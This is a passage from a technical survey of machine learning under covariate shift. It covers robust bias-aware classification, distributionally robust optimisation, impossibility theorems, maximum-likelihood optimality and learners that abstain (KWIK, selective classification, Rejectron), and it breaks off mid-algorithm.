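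In their experiments, Liu and Ziebart used regularisation to keep the estimated ratios moderate. On the standard datasets, they treated each variable as a view and assumed that it carried over if the measured divergence between its source and target distributions was below 0.1. This test compares only the inputs, so it can't show whether a variable helps predict the labels.

### Double weighting

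Segovia-Martín and colleagues weight both source and target examples. In their method, α(x) multiplies the features at target inputs, as the density ratio does in the RBA classifier, while β(x) weights the source examples. The two have to satisfy α(x) t(x) = β(x) s(x), so that the weighted source average estimates the right target quantity. One solution is

α(x) = min(C s(x)/t(x), 1) and β(x) = min(t(x)/s(x), C),

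where C is a cap chosen by the modeller.

The method uses importance weighting where the importance weight is below C. Where the importance weight is above C, the method keeps the source weight at C and the classifier becomes less confident. In terms of the previous remedy, g is proportional to min(t(x), C s(x)), the target density capped at C times the source density. If C is at or above the largest importance weight, the result is ordinary importance weighting. If C is below the smallest importance weight, the result is the RBA classifier, apart from a constant factor that θ can absorb.

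With C = 2 in the two-group example, examples from A keep their importance weight of 0.22 and their scores are unchanged. Examples from B get a weight of 2 instead of 8, and their scores are multiplied by 0.25. If the true probability of +1 is 0.80 in both groups, the classifier gives 0.94 in A and 0.66 in B, and its average loss is 0.81 bits. This loss is slightly lower than the halfway distribution's, and the largest weight is less than half as big. If the groups differ as in the table, the loss is 0.98 bits.

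Since α never exceeds 1, inputs that are common in the source but rare in the target no longer get the very large multipliers that can make the RBA classifier overconfident. The source and target can also each contain inputs that never occur in the other, because those inputs get zero weight.

Segovia-Martín and colleagues describe the benefit as a larger effective sample size. The error bound for the weighted averages is proportional to the largest source weight divided by the square root of the number of examples. Capping the source weights at B/√D, where B is the largest importance weight, therefore gives the same bound as importance weighting with D times as many examples. In the two-group example, lowering the largest weight from 8 to 2 corresponds to D = 16.

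This overstates the gain, because a smaller α also shrinks the quantity being estimated. Once the cap is below every importance weight, lowering it further only rescales α and β. Halving the cap then halves the sampling error and doubles θ, but the predictions stay the same. Until then, lowering the cap does reduce the influence of rare source examples, but it leaves fewer inputs at which the classifier can be confident.

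Cross-validation, the usual way to choose such a setting, scores a model on held-out source data, so it isn't valid under covariate shift. Segovia-Martín and colleagues instead pick the D with the lowest worst-case loss, which they can compute without target labels. That loss is an upper bound on the true target loss if the slack covers the sampling error in the averages. But their algorithm uses the smallest slack that leaves the adversary at least one labelling to choose. This may be too little to cover the error, so the bound is only approximate.

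### Losses other than log loss

The same adversary can play against a predictor with a different loss. Under 0-1 loss, a wrong label costs 1 and a right one costs nothing. Write δ(x) for the RBA classifier's log-odds at an input, which is the density ratio times the difference between the two labels' scores. Solving the game at that input gives

probability of predicting +1 = (1 + δ(x))/2,

with values below 0 or above 1 replaced by 0 or 1. For δ = 0.4 this is 70%, compared with 60% under log loss, and for δ = 1 it is 100%, compared with 73%. (Refitting θ for the new loss would change δ.) As the density ratio approaches zero, both predictions approach fifty-fifty.

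The 70% is how often the predictor should guess +1 so that the adversary gains nothing from favouring either label, not an estimate of how likely that label is. The worst-case labelling at such an input is fifty-fifty whenever δ lies strictly between −1 and 1. These numbers therefore can't be read as calibrated confidence, although guessing at these rates does limit the expected number of mistakes.

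When one mistake is worse than another, the cautious prediction shifts from fifty-fifty toward avoiding the worse one. Suppose that missing a pedestrian has a loss of 5 and braking at a shadow has a loss of 1. With no evidence about the label, the worst-case predictor brakes five times out of six. Its expected loss is then 5/6 whether or not there is a pedestrian, while braking half the time would have an expected loss of 2.5 if there is one.

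Ziebart used a similar table of penalties in his 2017 talk, where confusing an animal with a car was penalised five times as heavily as confusing a dog with a cat. He also presented object localisation, where a predicted box counts as correct if it overlaps the true one by at least 70%. The gain that Davey reported came from this work on specialised losses, not from work on covariate shift.

### Adversaries who choose the distribution

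In all these variants the target inputs are fixed and the adversary chooses only their labels. Other robust methods let the adversary choose the inputs, or the inputs and labels together.

An adversary who chooses only the inputs can make every frame a night frame, but can't change how often night frames contain pedestrians. Preparing for this adversary protects against a wrong guess about the mix of frames, but doesn't make up for a shortage of labelled night frames.

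In *Robust Learning under Uncertain Test Distributions*, Wen, Yu and Greiner (2014) analyse learning under shifting inputs as a game of this kind. Like Shimodaira, they find that the value of reweighting depends on whether the model class contains the true labelling. If it does, the adversary gains nothing by changing the mix of inputs, because that labelling is the best prediction at every input. Otherwise, the adversary can put more weight on the inputs where the model is wrong.

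Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) is a family of methods in which the adversary can choose any distribution within some distance of the source. In one common version, the distance is an f-divergence, which measures how unevenly the adversary has reweighted the source. The adversary can then reweight each input-label pair separately but can't introduce pairs that never occur in the source.

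Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, proved that for classification this version largely returns the ordinary classifier. To see why with 0-1 loss, suppose the adversary may at most double the weight of any pair. It does the most damage by doubling the weight of every mistake, so a classifier with a 10% source error has a worst-case error of 20%, and one with 15% has 30%. The classifier with the lowest source error therefore also has the lowest worst-case error, unless the adversary can push the error to 100%.

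In practice, learners train with a smoother loss. Hu and colleagues show that if the learner can choose any classifier, DRO still has a solution that predicts the best label for the source distribution. For a limited model with a single real-valued output, such as a two-label classifier, every stationary point of DRO is also a stationary point of ordinary training with a steeper loss, which makes the classifier more sensitive to outliers.

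These theorems don't apply to the RBA classifier, because their proofs require an adversary that can reweight each pair independently. Liu and Ziebart's adversary can't change the inputs, and its labels must jointly satisfy constraints on feature averages. Hu and colleagues list Liu and Ziebart's method as having a different kind of uncertainty set. In the two-group example, the RBA classifier gives +1 a probability of 0.51 in group B, compared with 0.80 from the ordinary classifier, but both predict +1 there.

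Hu and colleagues also tie the adversary's choices together. The user divides the source data into groups, and the adversary can change only the groups' proportions. On Adult, a standard dataset, they grouped the examples by label. Ordinary training had an error of 15.3% on unshifted data and a worst-case error of 30.4% over the permitted changes in proportions. Unrestricted DRO had the same worst-case error. The grouped version reduced it to 19.1%, but had an error of 18.7% on unshifted data. The user has to choose the groups based on knowledge of how the target might differ from the source.

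Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, analyse how large the adversary's set should be. They measure distance by the Wasserstein metric, the least average distance over which probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. Unlike an f-divergence, this lets the adversary use inputs that the source doesn't contain. They bound the excess loss on the target by

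L × (distance from the target to the nearest distribution in the set) + penalty(r) + a term that doesn't depend on r,

where r here is the radius of the set and L limits how fast the loss can change as the data move.

A larger radius brings the set closer to the target but increases the bound's penalty for caution. The corresponding bound for ordinary training includes the full distance from source to target but no penalty. According to Li and colleagues, earlier bounds only got worse as the radius grew, so they couldn't show any benefit from a larger set.

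Choosing the radius requires some knowledge of the shift. Li and colleagues find that DRO compares well when the shift's size is known but its direction isn't. If the direction is known but the size is badly underestimated, a method that fixes an acceptable loss instead of a radius can have the tighter bound. Both results compare upper bounds, and a smaller upper bound for one method doesn't prove that it has a lower loss on the target. Neither result covers the RBA classifier, whose adversary chooses only labels.

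## What the theory guarantees and what it assumes

The RBA classifier's average log loss on the target is the same under every labelling in the constraint set and equals the entropy of its predictions, as the derivation showed. A slightly more general version of that argument also shows how much the loss can change when an assumption fails.

### Equal loss under every allowed labelling

Let q be the classifier's probabilities and P any labelling. The average target loss under P, minus the entropy of q, is

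Σ_x t(x) Σ_y [P(y|x) − q(y|x)] [−log q(y|x)].

Substituting the classifier's formula, as before, makes log Z(x) cancel, because P and q both add up to 1 at every input. What remains is

loss − entropy = θ·(c_q − c_P),

where c_q and c_P are the source feature averages under q and P. If both labellings reproduce the measured average c, the right-hand side is zero. (The logarithms here are natural, so dividing by 0.69 converts the result to bits.)

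In the two-group example, where A is 90% of the source but 20% of the target, the entropy is 0.93 bits. In the table, the robust classifier gives +1 a probability of 0.83 in A and 0.51 in B, while the ordinary one gives it 0.80 in both.

| True share of +1 in B | True share of +1 in A | Ordinary classifier's loss (bits) | Robust classifier's loss (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 89% | 1.97 | 0.93 |
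| 35% | 85% | 1.42 | 0.93 |
| 80% | 80% | 0.72 | 0.93 |
| 100% | 78% | 0.41 | 0.93 |

The robust classifier's loss stays constant because its losses in the two groups offset each other. If every label in B is −1, its loss in B rises to 1.03 bits, but A must then contain more +1 labels to keep the source average at 0.6, and the loss in A falls to 0.52.

The ordinary classifier is the worst-case predictor for a target that matches the source, and it has the same property on the source. Its loss there is 0.72 bits under every labelling in the table.

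The ordinary classifier does better on the target than the robust one if more than about 67% of B is +1, and worse otherwise. Using the robust classifier therefore means accepting up to 0.52 bits more loss if B is favourable to avoid up to 1.04 bits of extra loss if it isn't.

In his 2017 talk, Ziebart argued that the adversarial loss is a meaningful bound on test error because it stays below the error of random guessing, while the usual bound after ordinary training can be higher than that. The robust classifier's bound never exceeds the 1-bit loss of a fifty-fifty guess, but in the two-group example it is only 0.07 bits lower.

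### The cost of a finite sample

Suppose the true source average is 0.6, but nine labels in a sample of ten are +1, so the sample average is 0.8. If the classifier matches 0.8 exactly, its entropy is 0.86 bits, but its true loss is 0.95 bits. The gap follows from the identity and equals θ times the error in the average, which is 0.31 × 0.2 = 0.062 nats, or 0.09 bits.

Slack in the constraint turns the equality into a bound. With slack ε and a positive θ, the fitted classifier's average is c̃ − ε, where c̃ is the sample average. If the true average is within ε of c̃, then

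entropy − 2εθ ≤ loss ≤ entropy.

With ten examples, c̃ = 0.6 and ε = 0.25, the entropy is 0.98 bits, and the true loss is between 0.91 and 0.98. With a thousand examples and ε = 0.025, the upper bound is 0.94.

A slack of one standard error won't always cover the sampling error. If the true average is 0.6, the average of ten labels falls within 0.25 of it 77% of the time. Doubling the slack raises this to 97%, but when c̃ is 0.6, it also raises the bound to 0.998 bits, barely better than guessing.

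Liu and Ziebart gave a general finite-sample bound in 2017. For k features and m source examples, with probability at least 1 − δ, the worst-case loss of the fitted classifier exceeds that of the best θ by at most

k log(2k/δ) / (4Mm).

M measures how sharply the training objective curves upwards around its minimum. The error in the gradient shrinks like 1/√m, and the excess loss depends on the square of that error, so the excess loss shrinks like 1/m.

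A squared penalty on θ makes M positive, but M may be small if the penalty is mild. With one feature between 0 and 1, a penalty of 0.01θ² and a thousand examples, the extra term at 95% confidence is 0.07 bits if the curvature comes only from the penalty. This is as large as the guaranteed improvement in the two-group example. The theorem also assumes accurate densities and an exact solution to the game.

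### When a premise fails

The guarantee requires the constraint set to contain the true labelling. Under covariate shift with exact averages, it always does, because the averages come from that labelling. If the target has a different labelling, the identity still holds, but c_P is now the source average that the target labelling would have produced.

Changes in the labels therefore hurt the robust classifier most where the source is dense. Suppose 80% of labels are +1 in both groups of the source, but only 20% are +1 in group B of the target. The robust classifier's loss rises from 0.93 to 0.96 bits, and the ordinary classifier's from 0.72 to 1.68. If the share falls to 20% in A instead, the robust classifier's loss rises to 1.21 bits, compared with 0.96 for the ordinary one. The robust classifier is confident in A because the source has many examples there, so it has little protection if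 the labels in A change.

Nor can data easily confirm the premise. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, point out that when there are far more possible inputs than examples, the same input is unlikely to occur in both samples. Any labels at all are then consistent with covariate shift. (How often the assumption fails in real data is an empirical matter, which the evidence on naturally occurring shifts addresses.)

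The guarantee also requires the density ratio. If the classifier uses an estimate r̂(x) in place of r(x), the identity becomes

loss − entropy = θ·Σ_x s(x) [r̂(x)/r(x)] Σ_y [q(y|x) − P(y|x)] f(x, y).

An estimate of the density ratio can be wrong by the same factor everywhere without affecting the predictions, since θ absorbs the factor. If the error varies between inputs, the guarantee no longer holds. Suppose the modeller believes that the target is half A and half B, when it is really 20% A and 80% B. The classifier then gives +1 a probability of 0.54 in B. Its entropy on the real target is still 0.93 bits, but its loss ranges from 0.86 bits if B is all positive to 1.01 bits if B is all negative, compared with 1 bit for giving both labels equal probability.

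Estimating the ratio at every input is itself a hard problem. Shai Ben-David, a computer scientist at the University of Waterloo, warns in his slides *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation* (2012) that learning the ratio may take unrealistically many examples from the target distribution.

Those examples need no labels, but they must be available. Liu and Ziebart acknowledge that some applications offer no good estimate of the target distribution in advance. They argue that large amounts of unlabelled data provide one in many batch settings, where all the target inputs are available before anyone needs a prediction. A lender with a year's loan applications on file is in that position, unlike the maker of a pedestrian detector that will first be used in snow next winter.

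### Low loss without calibration or accuracy

If 80% of B is +1, the robust classifier's answer of 51% there is badly miscalibrated, and B is most of the target.

This is consistent with the guarantee, because a predictor whose average loss equals its entropy can still be overconfident on some inputs and underconfident on others. The classifier is slightly overconfident in A, where its loss is 0.73 bits and its entropy is 0.65, and underconfident in B, where its loss is 0.98 and its entropy is 1.00. Weighted by target shares, the two gaps cancel exactly, so the classifier is neither overconfident nor underconfident on average.

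The source average allows any share of +1 labels in B, so no predictor that relies only on that average can be calibrated in B for every allowed labelling.

The guarantee doesn't limit the number of mistakes either. Anyone who needs a single label will take the more probable one, which is +1 in both groups. If B is all negative, that label is wrong for 82% of target inputs, as often as the ordinary classifier's. The log loss is still 0.93 bits because the predicted probability of +1 in B is 51%, which is close to 50%.

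A further problem is that the density ratio, and with it the classifier's confidence, can be high even where the source has hardly any data, if such inputs are rarer still in the target. Suppose we take a small group C out of B. It makes up one in 1,000 source inputs and one in 10,000 target inputs, so its density ratio is 10. After refitting, the robust classifier gives +1 these probabilities:

| | Group A | Group B | Group C |
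|---|---|---|---|
| Expected examples in a source sample of 1,000 | 900 | 99 | 1 |
| Share of target | 20% | 79.99% | 0.01% |
| Density ratio | 4.5 | 0.12 | 10 |
| Probability of +1 | 0.83 | 0.51 | 0.97 |

The classifier is most confident about C, the group for which it has almost no evidence. If every label in C is −1, the loss on each of its inputs is 5.2 bits, but C is so rare that it adds only 0.0005 bits to the average. The game allows this because it is scored only on average loss. For a pedestrian detector, a rare frame, such as one showing a person walking on a motorway, may be the one that matters most. Double weighting caps the multiplier at 1, but C could still get as much confidence as an ordinary classifier with the same θ would give it.

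### Impossibility results

Research on domain adaptation, the general problem of learning from one distribution to predict on another, has produced several proofs that covariate shift alone guarantees very little. Ben-David and colleagues consider a learner that has a labelled source sample and an unlabelled target sample and must choose a classifier with few target errors. They examine three assumptions:

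- covariate shift holds
- the source and target inputs look similar to a given class of rules
- one rule in the class has a low error on both distributions.

Earlier work had shown that learning is possible when the training and test inputs have similar distributions and a single rule has low error on both. Ben-David and colleagues proved that assuming covariate shift can't replace either condition.

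In one of their examples, the inputs are evenly spaced points on a line. The source contains only the odd-numbered points, all labelled 0, and the target contains only the even-numbered points, all labelled 1. Covariate shift holds, since no point belongs to both. The two sets of inputs also look similar, because any interval contains nearly the same share of each distribution. A rule that predicts 1 below some threshold and 0 above it can fit either distribution perfectly, but the best such rule for the source is wrong on almost the whole target.

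The general proof uses two labellings that agree on all source points and give opposite labels to every target point. The learner receives the same data in both cases, so its target error rates under the two labellings add up to 100%. For any learner and any sample size, the target error is therefore at least 50% at least half the time under one of the labellings.

The robust classifier's guarantee is compatible with this result because it is not a guarantee of low error. Every target point in the example has a density ratio of zero, so the classifier gives each label a probability of one half. Its loss is therefore exactly 1 bit under both labellings, which is the lowest loss any method could guarantee with the evidence available.

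Ben-David and colleagues also show that importance weighting can be the best or the worst choice on the same training data, depending on the target labels. In their example, source inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the target inputs all lie in a short final stretch. Source labels are 1, except for a band of 0s just before that stretch. The band is wider than the final stretch, so the best threshold rule for the source labels the band correctly and the final stretch incorrectly. If the target labels are 1, as covariate shift implies, this rule is wrong on the entire target, while importance weighting gets nearly all of it right with enough data. If the target labels are 0, the results are reversed.

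The second version violates covariate shift, but the proof restores it by interleaving source and target points in the final stretch, as in the example of odd and even points. Suppose the robust classifier's features are the label and the label times the position. The adversary can then make both labels equally likely in the final stretch and still match both source averages by relabelling the rest of the line, where there are no target inputs. The robust classifier's loss is therefore 1 bit in both versions, well below the disastrous loss in one and above the low loss in the other.

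In both examples, source and target barely overlap or don't overlap at all. Ben-David and Urner (2012), in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, proved that learning can be hard even when they overlap everywhere. Their lower bound, as Ben-David states it, assumes that the density ratio is at least 1/2 at every input. It also assumes that some rule in a known, very simple class is perfect on the target. The class has a VC dimension of 1, meaning that its rules can't produce all four labellings of any pair of inputs. To get a target error below ε with probability at least 1 − δ, a learner may still need a combined number of source and target examples of at least

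√((1 − 2(ε + δ)) × number of possible inputs).

There are about 10³⁰ possible black-and-white images of ten by ten pixels. For inputs of this kind, with ε and δ both at 10%, the formula gives roughly 870 trillion examples. Most of them can be unlabelled target inputs, according to Ben-David and Urner, and in some settings the number of labelled examples needed is close to that for an ordinary learning problem.

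It matters which distribution the simple class fits. If the learner knows a class containing a perfect rule for the source, ordinary training is enough, because

target error ≤ source error / smallest density ratio,

and more source data can push the source error towards zero. With noisy labels that no longer works. In the two-group example, the ordinary classifier's source error is 20% and the smallest density ratio is 0.125, so the bound is 160%.

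These constructions depend on neighbouring inputs having unrelated labels, which is unusual in practice. Ben-David describes a weaker assumption, that labels change abruptly only where inputs are rare. Copying the label of the nearest source example then works. The main sampling term in this method's error bound shrinks like m^(−1/(d+1)) for m examples with d input variables. With ten variables, halving that term takes 2,048 times as much data.

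The RBA classifier does not assume that nearby inputs have similar labels unless the modeller builds that assumption into the features, so it can predict fifty-fifty for an input very close to thousands of identically labelled source examples. Adding a smoothness assumption would leave the adversary fewer labellings to choose from.

### When ordinary fitting is optimal

When a model is well specified, meaning that some setting of its parameters gives the true labelling, the best response to covariate shift is to ignore it and use ordinary maximum likelihood. Maximum likelihood chooses the parameters that give the observed labels the highest probability. For a classifier, this is the same as minimising the unweighted log loss on the source data.

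Shimodaira had shown that for a well-specified model, unweighted fitting is better than any other weighting in the limit of many examples. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, proved that no method of any kind can improve on it by more than a constant factor (and a logarithmic term), once the sample is large enough. The excess loss, meaning the target loss above that of the true labelling, is at most a constant times

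Tr(I_T I_S⁻¹) × log(d/δ) / n

with probability at least 1 − 2δ, where n is the number of source examples and d the number of parameters. I_S and I_T are the Fisher information matrices of the source and the target, which measure how sharply the average loss rises as the parameters move away from their true values. The inverse of I_S describes how uncertain the source data leave each parameter, and I_T describes how much an error in that parameter costs on the target. The trace, Tr, adds up the costs. For any method, some true parameters within a given range lead to an expected excess of at least Tr(I_T I_S⁻¹)/(50n).

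The theorem doesn't require source and target to overlap. In Ge and colleagues' logistic regression example, the source inputs lie on the surface of a sphere, and the target inputs lie on a copy of that sphere moved a distance r in a direction that doesn't affect the label. The two surfaces meet only in a negligible set, so almost every target input has a density ratio of zero. The robust classifier would predict 50/50 for those inputs regardless of how much data it had, and importance weighting would have no source examples there to weight. Maximum likelihood's excess loss still falls towards zero in proportion to (d + r²)/n.

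However, n may have to be very large. In that example, the proof requires n to exceed a multiple of d⁴(1 + r⁶), which is about ten billion for d = 10 and r = 10. Ge and colleagues concede that this threshold may not be tight.

The two-group example shows how much the ordinary classifier's loss depends on its model being well specified. An ordinary classifier whose only feature is the label has one parameter, and it is well specified if the same share of each group is +1. The trace is then 1, and with a thousand examples the expected excess loss is less than 0.001 bits. The robust classifier's excess is 0.21 bits at any sample size. But if 85% of A and 35% of B are +1, the model is misspecified. The best possible loss is then 0.87 bits, the ordinary classifier's is 1.42 however much data it has, and the robust classifier's, with the same single feature, is 0.93.

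A model with a separate parameter for each group is well specified in both cases. Its trace is 0.2/0.9 + 0.8/0.1 = 8.2, so with a thousand examples its expected excess is only about 0.006 bits. With ten examples, the large-sample theory no longer applies, and one label determines the prediction for B. If the source contained no examples from B, the trace would be infinite.

Ge and colleagues argue that well-specified models are increasingly relevant because large modern models are flexible enough to approximate almost any labelling. But flexibility also makes the theorem harder to apply, because if a model can represent two labellings that agree on the source and differ on the target, I_S may be singular, which makes the bound infinite. Their upper bound also assumes that the training loss has a single minimum. They list dropping such conditions as future work, and note that earlier research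 proved plain fitting suboptimal for certain kernel classes, which have no fixed number of parameters.

Both results are minimax results. Ge and colleagues take the worst case over the parameters of a model assumed to be correct everywhere, including where there are no source data, whereas Liu and Ziebart take it over every labelling that reproduces the source averages. A modeller who has good reason to trust the model beyond the data gives up a lot by using the robust classifier. Liu and Ziebart acknowledge in their 2014 paper that their method is no panacea, and cite the No Free Lunch theorem, by which no learning method is best for every problem.

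### The Bayesian objection

A worst-case predictor treats an implausible labelling the same as a plausible one if both reproduce the source averages. A Bayesian would instead assign each labelling a probability and minimise the expected loss. Under log loss, the best prediction at each input is then the average of the possible labellings, weighted by their probabilities.

Suppose someone knows the source average, is 90% sure that the two groups are alike, and otherwise considers every share of +1 in B equally likely. Averaged over these beliefs, the probability of +1 is 0.80 in A and 0.77 in B. Under the same beliefs, predicting those probabilities has an expected loss of 0.77 bits, compared with 0.93 for the robust classifier. If B is in fact all negative, the loss from predicting them is 1.80 bits.

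A Bayesian who considers every share of +1 in B equally likely would predict 0.83 in A and 0.50 in B, almost the same as the robust classifier. A Bayesian can therefore object that the worst-case method still relies on unexamined assumptions about plausibility.

Those implied beliefs also change with the target distribution. If the target had the same mix as the source, the robust classifier would give +1 a probability of 0.80 in B. It gives 0.51 because B makes up 80% of the target. The source data are the same in both cases, and how common a kind of input is in the target is not evidence about its label. A Bayesian whose beliefs about the labels don't depend on the target mix would make the same prediction in both cases.

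One reply is that 0.51 is a choice about where to accept the risk of a large loss, not a belief, and that this choice can reasonably depend on how often each kind of input will occur. This is sound for a system that has to control its total loss, but it doesn't help a driver who wants to know how likely the shape ahead is to be a person.

Another reply is that someone has to supply the probabilities over labellings. A person can state them for two groups, but for photographs a modeller would have to say how probable each possible extrapolation is, and no source data can correct a mistake about regions the source never reached. The robust guarantee doesn't depend on those probabilities, so everyone who accepts the source averages and covariate shift should expect the same loss of 0.93 bits from the robust classifier, whatever they believe about B.

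The same disagreement affects how researchers measure the difficulty of adaptation. *On the Hardness of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Dong, Liu and Mao, 2026) keeps the covariate shift assumption but moves away from worst-case analysis. It represents the learner's uncertainty by a probability distribution over triples of a source, a target and a true classifier. A problem like the one with odd and even points then counts only as much as its probability, so a family of problems can be easy on average even if its hardest members are impossible. This makes the theory less pessimistic, but someone still has to specify the distribution.

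## Guarantees for learners that may decline to answer

Most guarantees for learners that may abstain require a labelling to agree with past observations more strictly than by matching source averages. The labelling must come from a class of rules the modeller chose in advance, and it must fit every observed label exactly. The rules that do so form the version space. An input is in dispute if two of them give it different labels.

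Suppose the source contains two examples: 1, which is negative, and 5, which is positive. If every rule in the class labels numbers above some threshold positive and the rest negative, the threshold must lie between 1 and 5. So 9 must be positive and 0 must be negative, and only numbers between 1 and 5 could be either.

If the positive numbers form an interval instead, 9 is in dispute too, because the interval must contain 5 but could end anywhere after it. The number 0 is still negative, since an interval containing both 0 and 5 would also contain 1, which is negative. If the positives could form two separate intervals, 0 would be in dispute as well.

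Whether an input counts as unknown therefore depends on the class, much as the robust classifier's caution depends on its features, and not on the density ratio. A number far from all the source examples gets a definite label if every fitting rule agrees on it, but that label can be wrong if the class does not contain the true rule. For example, if the true positives are the numbers from 4 to 6, a learner that considers only thresholds will label 9 positive instead of abstaining. Most of the results below assume that the class contains the true rule, an assumption called realizability.

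### Knows what it knows

*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) defines learning with abstention as a game. An adversary picks a true rule from a class that the learner knows, then presents inputs one at a time. For each input, the learner either makes a prediction or answers "I don't know". The learner loses the game if any prediction is off by more than a tolerance ε. It sees the label only after answering "I don't know".

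A "knows what it knows" (KWIK) learner must lose with probability at most δ and keep its total abstentions below a fixed limit, ideally one polynomial in 1/ε, 1/δ and the size of the problem. The adversary can choose each input in response to everything the learner has done, so the guarantee doesn't require later inputs to resemble earlier ones. Li, Littman and Walsh wanted this property for reinforcement learning, where a system's own actions determine what it sees next.

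When labels are free of noise and the class of rules is finite, the learner can keep the version space, which is the set of rules consistent with every label seen so far. It predicts when all these rules agree and abstains otherwise. The label revealed after each abstention rules out at least one rule, so a learner that starts with N rules abstains at most N − 1 times.

In one of their examples, a bar has 20 regular customers. One of them starts a fight whenever he is there, unless another, the peacemaker, is there too. The learner sees which customers have come in and predicts whether there will be a fight. There are over a million possible groups of customers, but only 380 ways to choose the instigator and the peacemaker, so the learner abstains at most 379 times.

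The number of abstentions can also be bounded when the class is infinite. Suppose each road in a network has a list of three known numbers, and the time it takes to travel the road is a weighted sum of them with unknown weights. A traveller has found that a road with the list (1, 1, 1) takes 3 minutes and one with (1, 0, 0) takes 1 minute. By subtraction, a road with (0, 1, 1) must take 2 minutes. The time for a road with (0, 0, 1) remains unknown. Each abstention adds a list that the traveller could not have formed by adding, subtracting or scaling earlier ones, so with three weights there can be at most three abstentions.

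Li, Littman and Walsh use this example to show how guessing can lead to a worse decision. Ordinary regression might set all three weights to 1, which fits both observations. In their network, a traveller who trusted those weights would keep taking a route that costs 13 and never discover that another costs 12. A traveller who knew which costs were still unknown would have a reason to try the other route.

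KWIK learning is much harder for some classes that look just as simple. *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions*, by Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum, considers rules that make exactly one input positive. An example is a lock with 20 switches that opens at a single setting. Until a KWIK learner has seen the lock open, any untried setting might be the right one, so it may have to abstain 1,048,575 times. A learner that predicts "closed" until it sees the lock open makes at most one mistake.

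Thresholds have the same problem. If the threshold can be any of about a million whole numbers, the adversary can present inputs in an order that makes each label eliminate only one rule. If it can be any real number, there is no limit on the number of disputed inputs. If the true threshold is 3, for example, the adversary can present 4, 3.5, 3.33, 3.25 and so on forever, and each new number is in dispute when it arrives.

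Most of this difficulty comes from forbidding mistakes altogether. Sayedi and colleagues show that a learner allowed k mistakes needs at most

(k + 1) × (number of rules)^(1/(k+1))

abstentions. With one mistake, the learner counts how many of the remaining rules favour each label. If the minority is smaller than the square root of the original number of rules, it predicts the majority's label, and otherwise it abstains. Each abstention then removes many rules, while a mistake leaves only a few. For about a million rules, the limit falls from over a million abstentions to 2,048 with one mistake, and to about 305 with two.

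Noise raises the number of abstentions even in easy cases. To predict the bias of a single coin to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence, Li, Littman and Walsh's learner abstains 738 times. They left open how to adapt the framework to cases where the true rule is outside the class.

### Detecting ambiguous cases

In 2016 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the safety of advanced AI, used KWIK learning to pose a broader problem. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, by Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, calls it inductive ambiguity identification. The problem is to design a system that detects when its training data leave the label of a new input badly underdetermined, and asks a person only when it needs to.

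They illustrate it with an old parable about a neural network the US army trained to distinguish Soviet tanks from American ones. All the photographs of Soviet tanks were taken on sunny days and all those of American tanks on cloudy days, so the network learned to measure brightness. Brightness and tank type both fit the training labels perfectly. A KWIK learner with both rules in its version space would abstain on a bright picture of an American tank because the rules disagree, and the true label it then received would eliminate the brightness rule.

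Taylor and colleagues wanted guarantees of the form "after a certain period, the system makes zero significant mistakes". This ruled out conformal prediction, which gives a set of possible labels that contains the right one at a chosen rate, such as 95% of the time. Even one error in twenty could be far too many, and the method also assumes that the order of the examples carries no information. Most active-learning guarantees assume either a very simple hypothesis class or a target distribution that the learner can sample during training. The second assumption fails if, for example, an enemy starts disguising its tanks once the classifier is in use. KWIK learning looked promising because it permits inputs chosen by an adversary.

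Taylor and colleagues acknowledge two limitations of KWIK learning. Efficient KWIK algorithms exist only for simple classes, such as small finite sets and linear functions with few variables. The guarantee also depends on realizability. In *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, a talk from the same year, Taylor doubted that this would hold in practice, because a system's hypotheses must fit in its memory and the universe is too large to fit there. One extension of KWIK tolerates some violations of realizability, but the number of labels it needs may grow exponentially with the number of variables, even for linear functions.

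Reducing either limitation worsens the other. A larger class is more likely to contain the true rule, but the rules that fit the training data will disagree on more inputs. If the class contains every rule that a large neural network can represent, then for almost any new photograph, some rule that fits the training photographs will mislabel it, and the system will ask about nearly everything. If the class is small enough to avoid this, it may lack a rule for tank type, and then the system won't detect any ambiguity.

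Taylor was exploring a Bayesian alternative in which the system's prior over possible labellings is wrong but contains a "grain of truth", meaning that anything likely under the correct prior is also reasonably likely under the system's. Her initial results suggested that a system could sometimes do well under this assumption while avoiding catastrophic behaviour, but the work was unfinished.

### Selective classification

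A classifier that learns from a batch of source examples and gets no further labels can also abstain. In *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010) studied the trade-off between such a classifier's coverage (the share of inputs it answers) and its risk (the error rate on those answers). If the labels are noise-free and the hypothesis class is realizable, a classifier that answers only where all hypotheses in the version space agree never makes an error.

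Under covariate shift this remains true for every target distribution, because the true rule is always in the version space. But the shift can reduce coverage to zero. With 99 source examples spread at random over a range, the gap where a threshold might lie contains about 2% of the source distribution on average. If all the target inputs fall in that gap, the classifier abstains on all of them.

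For other classes, coverage can be zero even without a shift. Suppose the positives form an interval but all the source examples are negative. Any new number could be positive, since a tiny interval around it would fit every observed label. The classifier therefore has to abstain on every input it hasn't seen, even after a million examples. Requiring zero errors is too strict here, because the true interval can't contain many inputs from a distribution that has produced a million negatives.

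### Rejecting groups of suspicious inputs

Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, allow a small error rate and let the learner examine a batch of unlabelled target inputs before it decides where to abstain. Their algorithm, Rejectron, works as follows:

1. Train a classifier h that fits all the source labels.
2. Search the class for another rule that agrees with h on every source example but disagrees with it on more than a fraction ε of the target inputs still accepted.
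3. If there is such a rule, reject every input on which it disagrees with h, and return to step 2.
4. If there is none, stop and use h on the inputs that remain.

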